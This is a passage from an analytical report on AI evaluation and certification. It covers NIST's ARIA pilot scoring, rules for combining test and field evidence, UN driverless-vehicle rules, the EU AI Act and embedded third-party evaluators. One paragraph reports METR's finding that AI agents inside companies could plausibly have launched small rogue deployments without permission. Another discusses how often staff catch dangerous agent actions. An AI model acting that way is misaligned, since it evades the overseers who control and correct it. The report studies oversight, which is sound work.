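NIST warns that comparisons across the columns are not meaningful, because each column covers a different application with a different task. The table therefore does not show that the meal planner is riskier than the travel planner. Comparisons within a column make more sense, although the scores come without margins of error and the three levels did not use exactly the same questions.

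Application B did best on the scripted test and worst with field testers, and application C did the opposite. A developer who ran only the scripted test would have been reassured about B and alarmed about C.

### How the combining rule changes the result

An application's overall score is the highest of its three scores. Application C's 6.30 comes entirely from the script, and its field score could have been anywhere from 0 to 6.30 without changing the result. Application B's overall score comes entirely from field testing.

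Other rules for the last step would give quite different numbers.

| Rule for the last step | Application A | Application B | Application C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level, as in the pilot | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three levels | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |
| Middle level | 2.36 | 3.55 | 3.39 |

Using a plain average would cut C's score by about a third, and using the middle level would cut it by nearly half. Ranking the columns, which NIST warns against, would put C above B under the first two rules and below B under the third.

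Safety is a good reason to take the highest score. If an application gives dangerous advice to ordinary users, a good result on a script should not offset that, as it partly would in an average. But the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high. If an application's true score is 3 at every level, and measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three measured scores will average about 3.85. The level with the fewest conversations is also the most likely to produce an extreme score, and Greenberg and colleagues say that C's high scores in model testing came from small samples.

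It is also unclear how much concern a given score should cause. Greenberg and colleagues describe 2.88 as low risk and both 4.29 and 6.30 as moderate, but the programme sets no thresholds, according to Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*. Without thresholds, readers can't tell whether using an average, which lowers application B's score from 4.29 to 3.38, would change its risk rating.

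The tree also allows a stricter comparison than the overall score alone. Greenberg and colleagues define one tree as no riskier than another with the same structure and rules only if every score in it is equal to or lower than the matching score in the other. If a new version of an application scored lower in red teaming but slightly higher in field testing, neither version would rank as less risky. This prevents a good average from hiding a new weakness. However, each application in the pilot had more than 25 question scores, so a new version would rarely be at least as good on all of them, and the method would often be unable to rank the two versions.

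### Why the meal planner did worse on the script

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap between application C's script and field scores. Users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the application may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals.

The published question scores count against the first explanation. Annotators answered the same five questions at all three levels, so the comparison can leave out users' opinions. On those questions, C averaged 6.30 on the script but only 2.84 in the field conversations. If users had overlooked the faults, the annotators should still have found them in the field conversations.

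The script somewhat supports the third explanation. Every prompt but the last asks for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, with a different condition each time, including a nut allergy, a budget of $50 and "the more raw, the better". Two prompts begin "Ok, thanks" whatever the application has just replied, whereas a person who got a useless answer would probably have complained or rephrased the question. The second explanation is still possible, since an application that needs a patient user could do badly on any script.

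Restricting the comparison to the five shared questions also changes the result for application B. It averaged 2.29 on the script, 3.74 in red teaming and 2.88 in the field, so red teaming becomes its worst level. The change comes partly from leaving out the users' questionnaires and partly from leaving out a question about low-value information, which annotators answered for red teaming and field testing but not for the script. For all three applications, that question scored 7.41 or 7.42 in the field and 4.69 in red teaming. Almost identical scores for a travel planner and a television guide are of very little use in evaluating either, yet including the question raised each application's field score from annotators by more than half a point.

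### Annotators and guardrails

Deciding whether an application had broken a guardrail was difficult. It could do so by releasing something prohibited or by withholding something permitted, so an annotator might need to know both what happens in a series and when it happens. Four annotators made 964 judgements about risk. In 223 of them, the answer to an earlier question meant that they gave no verdict on the guardrail. The rest divided as follows:

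| Verdict | Initial judgements | Calibrated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | None listed |

Calibration usually means that annotators compare their labels and agree on a common standard. Before calibration, annotators could not decide in 15% of cases, and they found violations in 29% of the cases they did decide. In the calibrated judgements, they found violations in 18%. If the two sets cover similar conversations, more than a third of the apparent violations disappeared once annotators had agreed on a standard.

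These totals do not show how often two people gave different verdicts on the same conversation, so they do not measure agreement. An outsider would need the paired labels to calculate Cohen's kappa. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* presents accounting for annotators' subjectivity as one of the aims of the process, and publishing the paired labels would be a simple way to do it.

Users and annotators also judged guardrails differently. In the field test of the television application, users' answers about spoilers produced a risk score of 0.0, while annotators' scores for guardrail violations averaged 3.26. The questionnaire covered only revealed spoilers, so it missed cases where the application withheld permitted information. Users who have not seen a series may also fail to recognise a spoiler, so an annotator who knows the plot is probably a better judge of this fault.

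### At most 19 people behind a field score

Greenberg and colleagues collected users' opinions from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Each field questionnaire score is therefore based on at most 19 people, and some may be based on fewer.

Application B shows how much can depend on a few answers. The typical user was neutral on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, yet the questionnaire score was 5.00, the highest of the three applications and seemingly a sign of dissatisfaction. Users gave each rating on a scale from 1 to 7, and the midpoint of that scale converts to 5.00.

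The other two questions scored 1.67 and 0.0, so the median of the five was 5.00. If the typical answer to one of the three neutral questions had been one step more favourable, the median would have fallen to 3.33 and the field score from 4.29 to 3.46. Red teaming would then have set the overall score, at 3.55. Using the mean of the five questions instead of the median would have had the same effect, so the finding that B did worst with ordinary users is fragile.

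A sample of 19 is also too small to reveal uncommon problems, and would almost certainly miss a fault that only one user in 1,000 encounters. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), an overview from the programme's launch, described future field tests with several thousand participants. The pilot was meant to be smaller, and its results are better evidence about the method than about the applications.

### Matching questions to the construct after the tests

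NIST chose which questions counted towards validity and reliability only after testing had ended, in a step it calls a crosswalk. Choosing this late can bias the result, because whoever does it can see or guess how each choice will affect the outcome. There is no sign that NIST chose questions to favour an application, and it had little reason to, since it was not trying to rank them. But because the matching was left until the end, annotators and users had often answered questions that did not correspond, as happened with spoilers.

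The index used only five of the 13 rating questions for field testers. NIST left out whether people trusted the application, whether they felt they could rely on it, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Excluding trust is defensible because trust adds to the risk only when the application is often wrong. But the answers about cooking and travelling were the closest the pilot came to measuring what people do with the advice, which is the main reason to involve users.

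The index also counts successful attacks without using red teamers' ratings of how hard they had to work, so an application that fails after an hour of effort could get the same score on that question as one that fails on the first attempt.

### How real was the field?

ARIA's field testing simulated real use, so it was not a field study. The pilot plan refers to "quasi-real world conditions", and NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Field Testers* told participants that the settings would mimic the real world. NIST asked them to imagine they wanted to plan a meal or a trip. The exercise was therefore more like the Oxford trial of medical advice than the trials in Penda's clinics.

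The ARIA pilot was more realistic than the Oxford trial in one respect, because participants could bring their own tastes, diets and travel plans, so they knew what they wanted and could judge whether a suggestion suited them. They also had a conversation on any topic before each scenario, which gave them some practice. But a person who asks for a recipe during a test may never buy the ingredients, and so never discover that the quantities are wrong.

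Other features made the tests easier to compare but less like ordinary use. All the scenarios were in English. The plan required developers to connect their applications to a common interface from NIST and to make each application start every session in the same state. The tests would therefore miss faults in a product's own interface and changes in how people use an application over several weeks.

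Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, told GovCIO Media & Research (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*) that a single number is often not enough to describe an AI system. The pilot supports this, since the level scores and the questions beneath them are much more informative than the overall score. NIST does not intend ARIA as a certification programme.

### From a pilot to a planning manual

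After the pilot, NIST said it would match questions to constructs while designing them, so that annotators and users answer corresponding questions. It also planned to explore weighting some questions more than others and to work on measuring the uncertainty in the scores. Measuring the uncertainty matters most, because without it a developer cannot tell whether scores at two levels differ by more than chance would produce.

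On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, by Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, while taking comments on a broader draft framework, TEVV-Athlon (NIST, 2026). The manual is more useful than the pilot report to an organisation planning its own evaluation, because it sets out the general components of an ARIA-style evaluation, while the pilot report describes how NIST tested seven particular applications. The organisation should choose its rule for combining scores before testing starts, because anyone who already had application C's three scores could justify an overall result of 6.30, 4.16 or 3.39 by choosing a different rule.

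## How certification combines test scores and field evidence

A certifier usually has many test results and much less evidence from real use, and the two may disagree. The rule for combining them can determine whether a product goes on sale.

### Four ways of combining the results

Suppose a certifier will approve a medical chatbot only if it gives dangerous advice no more than 1% of the time. Suppose also that the chatbot gives such advice for 5 of 1,000 test prompts (0.5%) and in 6 of 200 field sessions with patients (3%). Whether the certifier approves the chatbot depends on how it combines the two results.

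| Rule | What the certifier compares with the 1% limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gate at each stage | 0.5% in tests, then 3% in the field | Fails at the second gate |
| Single score, here a plain average | 1.75% | Fails |
| Pooling, with all data equal | 11 failures in 1,200, or 0.9% | Passes |
| Pooling, with test data counting one tenth | 6.5 failures in 300, or 2.2% | Fails |
| Safety case | No single number | Depends on whether the company can explain the higher field rate |

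When certification uses gates, a product has to pass every stage, so a good test score cannot make up for poor results with patients. Putting the tests first also protects patients, because a chatbot that fails the tests never reaches them. Human-factors validation of medical devices is one such gate. But every extra gate adds another chance of rejecting a safe product by bad luck. If five independent gates each wrongly fail a safe product 5% of the time, about 23% of safe products will fail at least one.

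A single score is easier to publish, but it depends on the formula used to combine the results, as it did in NIST's ARIA pilot. Taking the worst result, as ARIA did, would give 3% here instead of 1.75%.

Statistical pooling treats test prompts and field sessions as one sample. If each prompt and session counts equally, the tests mostly determine the pooled failure rate because there are five times as many of them. The company could lower that rate further just by running more tests, without changing anything for patients. With 10,000 prompts failing at the same 0.5% rate, the pooled rate would fall to about 0.55%.

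The certifier can reduce this problem by giving test data less weight, but then has to choose the weight. The chatbot passes if a test prompt counts for at least 0.8 of a field session and fails if it counts for less. The right weight depends on how closely the prompts resemble what patients type, and the certifier can't determine that from the failure counts alone.

The certifier should not pool the test and field results, because the tests and the field study are probably measuring different things. If the true failure rate were the same in both settings, there would be only about a 1 in 200 chance of at least six of the 11 failures occurring in the field sessions. Pooling makes more sense for two field studies in similar clinics.

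A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company might claim that its chatbot is safe for adults who contact a clinic outside opening hours. It would break this into smaller claims, for example that the chatbot recognises an emergency when given all the facts, that patients supply those facts, and that they act on the advice. The test prompts support the first claim, but the field sessions give reason to doubt the others.

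The company would then have to investigate the six failures. If all six patients had written in a second language, the company could add translation and repeat the field study, or limit the service to languages in which the service had worked. A formula would not lead to either remedy. However, the company writes the argument and selects the evidence, and competent reviewers may disagree about whether the argument is convincing.

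### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

A UN forum for vehicle standards approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The two sets have the same technical requirements but different legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, can adapt or decline.

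Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the United States, voted for the template on 24 June, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The binding regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, later than the forecast of about a month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

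Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the main parts of the template, based on the draft from January:

- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, a set of procedures for controlling risk from development until after sale. Internal and external auditors check it periodically.
- It tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and has to show that the simulation is credible.
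- It defines the conditions in which the system may drive, such as types of road, speed limits and weather.
- It writes a safety case to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- After sale, it monitors the vehicles, investigates safety problems and reports them to the authorities. A recorder in each vehicle stores the necessary data.

The safety case brings the other evidence together. The rules require a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, but Sidley notes that they set no numerical performance requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that Japan's representative told the forum the drafts relied less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. A manufacturer still needs an audited safety management system and credible test tools, however persuasive its argument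 is.

The EU had already taken a similar approach in its own rules for fully automated vehicles. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the rules require documentation of the systems' safety in addition to performance tests because the systems are complex.

Safety cases are harder to write for newer designs in which one AI model does everything from recognising a cyclist to steering, because the manufacturer has no separate parts to examine and argue are safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN working group consider whether such systems need their own requirements. Japan was concerned that investigators might be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

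### What monitoring can trigger after approval

Under the UN rules, a crash or other safety problem can lead to an investigation, a report to the authorities and a change to the system. The manufacturer must also use what it learns to revise its list of hazards. For example, if a car repeatedly brakes too late for cyclists at dusk, the manufacturer might update the software or stop the system from driving at that time. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an explanatory text that the European Commission proposed in April 2026 also links monitoring, analysis and updates.

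The January draft set thresholds for what manufacturers must report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group for carmakers, objected that one threshold covered any injury needing medical attention, which might include someone who bought a bandage at a pharmacy. It also objected to a threshold covering vehicles that had to be towed, because minor sensor damage can make an automated car undrivable. These objections are reasonable if the reports are meant to measure harm, but weaker if they are meant to help notice problems early, since a minor collision may have the same cause as a fatal one.

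Because the rules set no numerical limits, such as a maximum number of crashes, an authority has to judge whether a series of reports means that the risk has become unreasonable. It also has to tell other countries, because they may have accepted its approval. A proposal to amend the older UN rule on automated lane-keeping would give authorities 14 days to enter information about remedial action in a shared database, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

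Authorities would prefer to act before anyone is hurt. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on leading indicators, which measure precursors of crashes, such as driving too close to the car in front. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the researchers used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This is promising, but some of the success is unsurprising because a car about to hit another is usually close to it. The drivers in the dataset were also human, and automated systems may crash for different reasons.

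### The EU AI Act: later dates and no mandatory template

The EU's AI Act uses field evidence mainly to check the result of an earlier assessment. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 72 then requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from the organisations that use it. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

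Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates. Requirements for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Requirements for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules that classify a system as high-risk also start on these new dates, so the monitoring duty will apply to few systems until then.

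The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, instead of adopting a binding template as the original Act required. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the guidance for September 2027. Guidance is more flexible, which is useful because a hospital triage tool and a program for ranking job applicants probably need different plans. But if each provider defines a failure in its own way, authorities will find it hard to compare two hiring tools.

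The guidance also leaves providers little time to prepare, because it is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply. A provider that learns in September that it should have recorded how often staff override its system may have to redesign the software by December, so sensible providers will decide what to record long before the guidance appears.

Monitoring under Article 72 covers more than the Act's separate duty to report serious incidents. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but not near misses. If a nurse catches a dangerous recommendation in time, the provider may learn about it through monitoring, but the event is not a serious incident.

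A conformity assessment counts as certification only when a notified body (an independent organisation that a government has designated for the purpose) carries it out. For most Annex III uses, the provider can do the assessment itself, and the CE marking is then the provider's own statement that the system complies.

### Outside assessments that are not certification

NIST published a draft guide, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The guide sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The organisation chooses "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. It could therefore plan model-level tests and field studies together.

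An organisation using TEVV-Athlon sets its own objectives, and no outside body has to confirm that it met them, so the method is not certification. Two hospitals could follow it and use different tests for the same chatbot. That is useful for a hospital with unusual patients, but a buyer could not treat "assessed with TEVV-Athlon" as a mark of safety.

A group at Carnegie Mellon University has developed a method for outside assessors. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a distinction from accounting. They use "audit" for a check of a system's results, usually after release, and "assurance" for a broader examination that also covers how people built and managed the system. Their prototype has four parts:

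- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life
- interview questions for everyone involved, from managers to end users and the people the system affects
- a rubric for comparing the system and the way people built it with good practice
- a template for a report that recommends improvements

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a government agency, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system. The evidence is limited because they ran both trials themselves and did not try to show that better processes cause better results. An assessor who finds excellent procedures at the housing agency would still need to check whether the right people got housing. The prototype also produces recommendations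 rather than certification.

AI companies have recently given outside evaluators much closer access. In its earlier review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR worked largely from documents and answers to its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists these materials as a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can use such evidence to test the company's argument, but nearly all of it comes from the company.

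METR got more direct access for a wider exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, which run without permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. This conclusion is about deployed systems, so it depends on the companies' security and monitoring as well as on what the models can do.

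The newest arrangements place evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

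The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because they work for a regulator that can restrict what the bank does, whereas METR can only report what it finds. The evaluators also do not certify that a model meets an agreed set of requirements. But they can learn how a company's staff supervise its agents, which is valuable field evidence that an outside certifier would struggle to get. Certification could eventually use such access if a public body set the requirements and could act on the reports.

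### Which claims need which evidence

A certifier needs the right kind of evidence for each claim before any rule for combining evidence can help. Some claims need model-level tests because field evidence would come only after the harm had happened. Testing the model can't settle other claims, because they depend on people or workplaces.

| Claim | Main evidence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives no useful help with biological weapons | Attempts by experts to obtain such help before release | One success in the field could be a catastrophe |
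| A driverless car has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers | Simulation and controlled tests at first, then mileage | Fatal crashes are too rare to measure before sale |
| Staff notice and stop an agent's mistakes | Observation, logs and planted faults | The result depends on workload, training and how often the agent is right |
| An agent acts alone only on low-risk tasks | Usage logs | Users can change how much they approve in advance |
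| The system is still as safe as when it was approved | Monitoring | Users and workplaces can change while the model stays the same |

The first two rows reflect how much data it takes to show that an event is rare. By the rule of three, a company would need about 3 million sessions without a harmful event to establish with 95% confidence that such events occur in no more than one session in a million. It could not collect that many before release. In the United States, fatal crashes occur about once every 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive roughly 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was no higher. That is about 40 times the mileage in the Waymo study discussed earlier.

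Model-level tests do not measure such low rates directly either. In the weapons case, testers look for the capability itself. If experts who try hard for weeks cannot get useful help from a model, an ordinary user is unlikely to get it by accident. This argument depends on how hard the testers tried and whether later techniques might succeed, so the certifier should ask about both. In driving, engineers can run thousands of simulations of a child running out from behind a van. This is much safer than waiting for it to happen, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated child, van and brakes are, so the UN rules require evidence that the simulation is credible.

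Claims about human oversight need field evidence. Five alert volunteers in a demonstration may catch mistakes that tired staff would miss when approving hundreds of payments a day. A certifier could test staff by planting faulty requests, but it should choose at random which customers' staff to test, to avoid selection effects.

An agent's autonomy in practice can also differ from what the certifier tested. If users approved every action in the tests, the certificate would not cover the many Claude Code sessions in which experienced users choose automatic approval. The certifier could test both settings or make individual approval a condition of the certificate. Either way, it would need logs to know which setting people used.

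Many claims need both kinds of evidence. Before an agent goes to customers, a model-level test can measure how often it attempts something dangerous. A field study can then measure how often people stop it. If the agent attempts a dangerous action in 1% of tasks and staff stop 90% of those attempts, a dangerous action gets through in about one task in 1,000. But this calculation assumes that the attempts in the test resemble those in actual use. If staff mostly catch the obvious attempts, the ones they miss may also be the most damaging.

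### Certificates that expire or come up for review

A certificate describes a system at one point in time, so its validity needs conditions, the simplest of which is an expiry date. Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last no more than four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems. That is a long time for software whose developer may replace the model several times a year.

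The Act therefore requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change not foreseen in the first assessment that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing changes in advance, such as monthly retraining within stated limits. This is a sensible way to handle routine updates, provided the assessor checks the limits as carefully as the original model.

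However, the definition covers only changes to the AI system. Suppose a clinic buys a certified chatbot for its adult patients, and over two years most of them come to trust it so much that they stop calling a doctor. The model and its intended purpose are the same, so this does not count as a substantial modification. Monitoring is the only part of the Act's procedure likely to detect the change in patients' behavior.

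A change of setting can also make the original evidence irrelevant. A driverless car that has proved safe on dry motorways may not be safe in snow. The UN rules therefore require the manufacturer to state the conditions in which the system can drive, but manufacturers will often want to add a road or a city. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that small changes should not require full recertification. This is reasonable if the manufacturer has to identify and test what is different about the new place. Otherwise, a long series of small changes could leave the car driving in conditions far from those in which it was tested.

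UN vehicle rules allow some changes without a completely new approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver-assistance systems, has a chapter on modifying a vehicle type and extending its approval. METR follows a similar principle in its reviews. METR (2026) promised to publish another review of Anthropic's risk report if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

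A certifier can also use monitoring to trigger a review. Suppose it approves a chatbot with a failure rate of 1% and requires someone to check a random sample of 100 sessions every week. Four or more failures in a week lead to a review. If the true rate stays at 1%, chance alone will trigger a review about once a year. If the rate rises to 3%, the sample will trigger a review in about 35% of weeks, so detecting the change will typically take about three weeks. Lowering the trigger to three failures would detect the change sooner but cause about four unnecessary reviews a year instead of one.

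The certificate should also state what happens during a review. The company might have to return to an earlier version, limit the service to low-risk questions or withdraw it. Without an agreed response, the company can spend months disputing the cause while people keep using the system.

If strict conditions require an expensive assessment for every change to a model, a company may delay a safety repair to include it in the next major release. The certifier can avoid this by allowing urgent repairs at once and checking them afterwards, but it must then ensure that companies do not describe ordinary updates as urgent.

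### The dispute over cost and discretion

The driverless-vehicle rules have produced the most detailed argument about how much judgement a certifier should have. In its comments on the January draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the template but objected to much of the proposed process. It pointed out that there is no agreed measure of a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must consider "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the draft did not specify how many scenarios would be enough. Nor did it specify how long a review could take, how a manufacturer could appeal, or whether an independent reviewer had to come from outside the company.

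The group also considered parts of the draft too detailed, such as a requirement to document the qualifications of staff who work on simulation. This is compatible with the complaint about vagueness, because a rule can be vague about how safe a car must be and very specific about paperwork. Both problems would raise costs, which small manufacturers would find harder to pay. According to the draft's preamble, quantitative data on costs were lacking, so regulators could not say whether the benefits justified them.

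The proposed alternative has problems too. The group wants measurable requirements, but it quotes a US regulator's view that the data and methods for them do not yet exist. Until they do, it would rely on the standard of no unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure. It would also prefer that US regulators review documents and focus on enforcement once cars are on the road, rather than approve safety cases beforehand. This would be cheaper and faster, but more of the evidence would come from crashes. The group has a financial interest because its members would have to pay for the assessments, but that does not make its specific criticisms wrong.

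The group also fears that lawyers could use a manufacturer's safety case against it after a crash, and wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. Without protection, a company has a reason to write less frankly about hazards, and a safety case is much less useful if its author leaves out the weak points. But protection could prevent an injured person from proving that the company knew about the fault.

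The United States is unlikely to copy the UN rules into law because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and federal standards have to be objective. Instead, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and monitoring, and will accept comments until at least 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA has also asked to continue mandatory incident reporting in a form it describes as less burdensome and more focused on safety-critical information. Lighter reports may be an improvement if companies complete them properly, but they could also omit details that investigators later need.

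There is a good case for giving authorities some discretion, because a manufacturer that knows every test in advance can design its car to pass them, and no fixed list could include everything that happens on a road. Discretion is riskier where countries recognise one another's approvals, because a manufacturer could apply to the most lenient authority and then sell its cars in the other countries. GlobalAutoRegs reports that when Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements for expertise applied to authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere, the United Kingdom's representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting it. A weak approval could therefore take effect in countries whose authorities are not required to have the expertise to check it.

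The UN working party submitted a guidance document in November 2026 to help authorities interpret the rules consistently, and has started workshops for them to compare experience. Authorities could also limit their discretion by announcing beforehand what would count against a safety case. In the chatbot example, the certifier could say before testing that it would reject the chatbot if its field failure rate was above 1%, unless the company fixed the cause and repeated the field study. The certifier would still have to judge whether the fix was good enough.
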